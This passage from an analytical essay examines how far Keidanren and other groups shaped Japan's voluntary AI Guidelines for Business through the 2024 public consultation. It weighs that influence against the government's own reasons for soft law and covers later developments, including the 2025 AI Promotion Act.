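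The entry on benefits includes two requests from the comments. One was for the ministries to make clear what a company gained by following the guidelines, and the other was for the text to mention creativity and scientific discovery as well as productivity. Either could be Keidanren's. The first resembles the request for incentives that Keidanren's vice chair Nobuhiro Endo made at the ministries' meeting a few weeks later.

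In a later edition, the ministries could still adopt a request that they had noted. They have issued several later editions, including 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.01版）* (2024) and the edition summarized in 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026). But a change made two years later, after further consultation, would be much harder to trace to a comment from February 2024.

### Flexibility was easier to get than detail

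Six of Keidanren's requests would clearly have given companies more freedom. The ministries accepted the five on stakeholders, manipulation, the two lists of examples and business users' duty to inform, but not the one on human involvement. Of the requests that were mainly for more explanation or detail, they accepted only the one about who explains what to whom.

Time was a practical reason for this, since the ministries published version 1.0 only two months after the public comment closed. Officials could add "for example" or "within a reasonable range" quickly, but a method for estimating the impact of AI risks would have taken much longer. The ministries also told other commenters several times that they could not easily be more specific, because the right measures depended on the model and the service.

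Keidanren had asked for both predictability and flexibility in October 2023, but it got more flexibility than predictability from the consultation.

### Keidanren's absence from the list of supporters

The ministries also printed an entry for opinions in favour of soft law. Keidanren is not among the eleven organisations listed there, which include JEITA, Google, Microsoft Japan, SoftBank, the US Chamber of Commerce and an association of consumer advisers.

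Keidanren's absence from the ministries' list does not mean that it opposed voluntary guidelines. The ministries may have left out a supportive comment, or Keidanren may have concentrated on particular passages and seen no need to praise a decision already made. The organisations on the list did not necessarily endorse soft law itself either, since some of the comments in the entry welcome the merger of the older guidelines or discuss copyright.

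One of Keidanren's successful requests, about business users, also assumed that the guidelines would be voluntary. The organisations that made it were arguing about wording, and the ministries filed it under a heading about revising the text to use language suitable for soft law.

The response document shows that Keidanren helped to soften and clarify several passages. It contains no evidence that Keidanren's comments in 2024 were the reason the guidelines were voluntary. The draft was already voluntary before the consultation began, and none of the printed entries naming Keidanren contains an argument for keeping it voluntary.

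## Other explanations for the voluntary result

A ministry cannot create penalties by publishing guidelines, because penalties require a statute. The three documents that the ministries were merging in 2023 were also already non-binding. Keidanren therefore deserves credit for the voluntary result only if the government might otherwise have chosen binding rules and Keidanren persuaded it not to.

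### METI's decision in 2021

METI had rejected general binding rules two years before the merger began. In January 2021 one of its study groups published an interim report on AI governance, *我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021). METI summarized the 18 comments it received from Japan and abroad in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). JEITA's *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021) supported non-binding guidance rather than binding rules across all sectors. METI's report had already taken that direction, so the idea did not originate in the consultation.

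METI reached the same conclusion in the revised report that July. It later defended this conclusion in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022), its replies to 12 comments on its governance guidelines. METI wrote that AI was still developing and that the risks varied with the use and the design. It also quoted a passage from the July report that gives industry's opinions and a government handbook meant to teach consumers about AI as two further reasons why general duties were unnecessary for now.

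That passage, from METI itself, is the best evidence that business helped shape the choice. But METI did not say whose opinions it meant, and it left the commenters' names out of its summaries. One of the comments it printed in 2021 matches JEITA's almost word for word. BSA, a lobby group for software companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and SAP, also published its submission, *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021). It is unclear whether Keidanren sent one or took part in the study group's work. METI could have known Keidanren's views from Keidanren's comments on the European Commission's White Paper in 2020, but Keidanren's detailed objections to the EU's AI Act came a month after METI's July report. Keidanren may well have been part of the "industry" METI had in mind, but nothing shows that METI meant Keidanren in particular.

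One commenter on the governance guidelines argued that they would have little effect without legal force. The commenter wanted METI to say that parts of them might become binding, and to have a third party monitor and certify companies. METI replied that it had not ruled out rules for particular sectors, but it stood by its conclusion on general rules.

Japan's preference for non-binding texts predates Keidanren's first AI strategy, which was published in 2019. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) describes the AI principles that Japan took to the G7 in 2016 as non-binding.

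Government and ruling coalition officials had already said in November 2023, before the 2024 public comment, that they were not considering penalties for companies that ignored the planned guidelines, The Japan Times reported.

### Other organisations that wanted the same

Keidanren was one of many organisations that favoured a voluntary approach. On 27 October 2023, ten days after Keidanren published *AI Utilization Strategy II*, BSA commented on a "skeleton draft", an outline of the planned guidelines that the government had already put online. It welcomed the outline's "voluntary and risk-based approach" (BSA, 2023).

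Like Keidanren, BSA asked for a change before the ministries made one. The skeleton had five kinds of company, including "algorithm developers" and "AI training implementers". BSA asked the ministries to simplify these, preferably into AI developers and deployers. The January draft had three kinds, and BSA (2024) welcomed the simplification. Others may have asked for it too, and the ministries did not adopt BSA's two categories, but the order of events suggests BSA's influence at least as strongly as most of the evidence suggests Keidanren's.

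The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade body, also praised the non-binding approach. Its comments (CCIA, 2024) are dated March, after the consultation had closed, and the ministries do not list it among the commenters. The comments therefore show what the industry thought, but they are poor evidence that it influenced the text.

| Organisation | View of the voluntary approach | What else it wanted |
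|---|---|---|
| BSA | In favour | A definition of high-risk uses, impact assessments for them, and no mention of external audits |
| CCIA | In favour | International categories of company, and fair competition left to existing law |
| Japan Association of New Economy | Reserved its final view | Clearer separation of existing legal duties from voluntary steps, and possibly certification |
| JEITA | On the ministries' list of supporters | Softer verbs, and more lists marked as examples |
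| Google | On the ministries' list of supporters | More limits such as "within a reasonable range" |
| Consumer advisers' association | On the ministries' list of supporters | Public support for education about AI |

The consumer advisers stand out because they had no costs of their own to avoid. In a comment that the ministries' response document attributes to them alone, they argued that regulating AI use would not by itself remove the risks and could create new ones as people found unexpected ways to use it. They wanted companies to make voluntary efforts and consumers to understand the dangers. One group does not represent the whole consumer movement, but its support makes it harder to claim that only business wanted soft law.

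Six organisations, including JEITA and the Asia Internet Coalition Japan, asked the ministries to make the language fit a voluntary document. Their comments included requests to stress the lack of legal force more strongly and to replace "should" with "is expected" or "is important". Keidanren was not one of them, although it made similar requests about individual passages. The ministries changed one sentence. It had told companies to recognise a duty to use AI for the good of society, and the new version only asked them to be conscious of using it that way.

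If Keidanren had stayed silent, the ministries would still have heard the case for soft law from American technology companies, Japanese electronics firms and a consumer group. Business opposition to binding rules may have mattered a great deal, but Keidanren's share of that influence is hard to separate, particularly because large companies often belong to several business associations.

### The government's own reasons

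Officials also had reasons independent of lobbying to prefer soft law. Yoshinaga, who sat on the ministries' panels, gives three and notes that they appear in the preface to the guidelines. The government saw AI as a remedy for labour shortages in an ageing country, thought that laws would lag behind the technology, and thought that detailed rules could stifle innovation. Companies also make the last two arguments, so we can't tell from the preface whether they persuaded officials or officials persuaded them.

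The researcher Ichikawa offers a different explanation in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Ichikawa mainly argues that the Japanese public worries less than Western publics about future AI threatening humanity, so there is little demand for strict rules in advance. Ichikawa adds that such rules are hard to enact in Japan's legal system and to revise quickly.

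The point about public attitudes may be right about fears of superintelligence, but it does not fit the consultation very well. Many individuals, worried about their drawings, voices and jobs, asked for strict rules. They were hardly a representative sample of the public, but the ministries could not have thought that nobody wanted regulation.

A better explanation is how Japanese companies treat official guidance. According to Yoshinaga, they tend to follow guidelines even without a legal duty, because ignoring them could damage their reputation, lose them government support or bring stricter rules later. Some commenters agreed. One comment, in an entry that names Google, JEITA and two other organisations, warned that Japanese companies tend to treat guidelines as practically compulsory while foreign companies tend to feel no obligation, which would put Japanese firms at a disadvantage.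 This helps explain why businesses argued so hard over single words in a document without penalties. It also means officials could choose soft law and still expect substantial compliance, at least from large companies. Ichikawa points out that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious users ignore them.

Yoshinaga also argues that firms become implicitly committed to following guidelines they help to write. The seats that NEC, Fujitsu and others held on government panels may therefore have helped the ministries to influence the companies, as well as the other way round.

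### The G7 and compatibility with other countries

The Hiroshima AI Process clearly affected the text, sometimes against the wishes of business. Eleven organisations, including BSA, Google and JEITA, asked for a narrower or clearer definition of "advanced AI systems". The ministries answered that they were quoting the G7's definition. A commenter said that "comply" sounded like a legal obligation and suggested a softer word. The ministries refused to change it because they were using the Japanese translation of the G7 text.

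The G7 process cannot explain why the guidelines were voluntary. The European Union took part in it while preparing a binding AI Act, so a country could accept the G7's principles and still pass a law. Ichikawa argues that Japan cared about international compatibility because it could not set worldwide standards as the United States or the EU could. In early 2024, this concern encouraged some politicians to propose legislation.

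### Stricter options under discussion

When officials ruled out penalties in November 2023, they were still considering a certification system for AI developers and rules for eight industries, including finance, medical care and broadcasting. Both ideas could help businesses as well as restrict them. The Japan Association of New Economy suggested certification in its comments on the draft, so that companies could officially advertise that they followed the guidelines. Sector rules also fitted METI's 2022 position, and Japan had already changed its traffic law to allow some driverless vehicles.

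The most serious alternative came from the governing Liberal Democratic Party. In February 2024, while the public comment period was still open, members of its AI project team proposed an outline for a law on responsible AI, which BSA (2024) described in comments that April. The law would have given designated developers of foundation models seven duties, including internal and external safety testing and publishing their models' capabilities and limits. Developers would have reported regularly to the government or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute, a public body that works on testing AI. The drafters called this co-regulation, meaning that the state would supervise while companies helped work out the details.

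BSA supported the aims but opposed compulsory outside testing, because it thought the standards for such tests were immature and worried that testing would expose trade secrets. It also preferred rules for high-risk uses to rules for particular models, much as Keidanren had told the EU in 2020. BSA said it would support a legal framework for high-risk uses.

Ichikawa doubts that the party's main aim was to reduce risks within Japan, and thinks its members wanted to keep Japan from being criticized for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. Whatever the motive, the proposal shows that binding rules were a real possibility in 2024.

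The party, however, wanted minimal legislation for extremely risky models alongside general guidelines, so its proposal was not really a rival to the guidelines. The law would have covered a few developers of powerful models, while the guidelines were for every company that built, supplied or used AI. When the Asia Internet Coalition Japan asked the ministries how the two would fit together, the ministries only noted the question. A search for Keidanren's influence on the choice between soft and hard law should therefore examine what became of the party's proposal at least as closely as the guidelines.

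### Rights holders and individuals

Artists, publishers and many individuals wanted binding rules on training data. The comments in the response document include demands for a law instead of guidelines, penalties for infringement, payment for works used in training, and a way for creators to opt out. Some people wanted to ban generative AI or require a licence to use it.

The most detailed case came from four groups, including associations of digital publishers and magazine publishers and a group of lawyers who fight online piracy. They cited an estimate that pirate manga sites had caused about ¥381.8 billion of damage in 2023. They argued that such sites are easy to recognise, so the law should treat it as infringement when an AI company trains on copies it knows, or should know, are pirated. Failing that, they wanted the guidelines to say that companies must not do it.

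The ministries noted this and made no change. On copyright in general, they referred to the separate work of a government subcommittee. They told people worried about illegal training data that the guidelines already assumed companies would obey the law, which does little to answer critics who think the law allows too much.

The ministries gave supporters of soft law a warmer reply, thanking them for their agreement, but they did not give business what it wanted on copyright. The Asia Internet Coalition Japan was named in an entry that included a proposal to delete the item on protecting personal data and intellectual property in advanced AI. The ministries noted that proposal too, but kept the item. Leaving the law unchanged suited AI developers better than artists, but the ministries had not engaged with either side's arguments.

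The ministries also accepted some changes in wording that individuals requested. After one person asked for information about the dangers of AI systems, they agreed that companies should explain the risks as well as the advantages. They accepted another change so that companies would say whether and how far they used AI. They tried to satisfy both sides on records of how AI systems work. The Recording Industry Association of Japan wanted companies to keep records long enough for rights holders to use them, while the Asia Internet Coalition Japan worried about privacy. Under the new text, companies should consider the need to prove claims for damages, among other things, when choosing how long to keep records.

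So the ministries were willing to add some duties to a voluntary document at the request of people with no lobby, but they would not use it to settle whether AI companies needed new legal obligations.

### The Act of 2025 and the later guidelines

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. It contains no penalties and none of the seven duties in the party's proposal. It set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and lets the government ask companies for information, study cases of misuse and give guidance.

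The Act fits the view that the government had its own lasting preference for soft law, since the government made much the same choice in a different process a year later. But a government that had yielded to business in 2024 might have done so again in 2025. The disappearance of the seven duties would be a better place to look for influence, because it was a specific change. BSA is on record objecting to some of the duties, though the result went further than it had asked. Those objections alone don't show that BSA caused the change, and they are even weaker evidence that Keidanren did.

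On 19 December 2025 the new headquarters published guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. These are separate from the AI Guidelines for Business and also address public bodies, research institutes and citizens. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), noted that the new guidelines contain no penalties and do not mention publicly naming companies, a possibility the press had reported. It still advised companies to take them seriously. The Act lets the government take "other necessary measures" against improper uses of AI without defining them, and following the guidelines could help directors show that they had done their duty if something went wrong.

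The ministries updated the business guidelines in November 2024 and March 2025 and issued version 1.2 in 2026. In December 2025 the secretariat of MIC's governance study group set out its plans for the next edition. A survey of companies in five associations had found that 81% knew of the guidelines but only 46% used them. Respondents and panel members complained about the length, the abstract wording and the lack of any reward for following them. The officials proposed a user guide, a chatbot and possibly prizes for good practice, but did not propose making the guidelines binding.

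The officials did propose a way to estimate the impact of risks, which only Keidanren had requested in early 2024. One option was to multiply the severity of a harm by the number of people or things it could affect. The other was to multiply the expected loss from an accident by its probability, so that a 1% chance of losing ¥100 million would count as a risk of ¥1 million. The officials attributed the demand to panel members and to their recent survey, which covered five associations but not Keidanren. Keidanren's request may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but other companies had by then run into the same problem.

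The plans went against Keidanren's earlier wishes on human involvement. The officials suggested requiring a person's approval before AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, perform any high-risk operation. This was much stronger than the sentence Keidanren had objected to in 2024.
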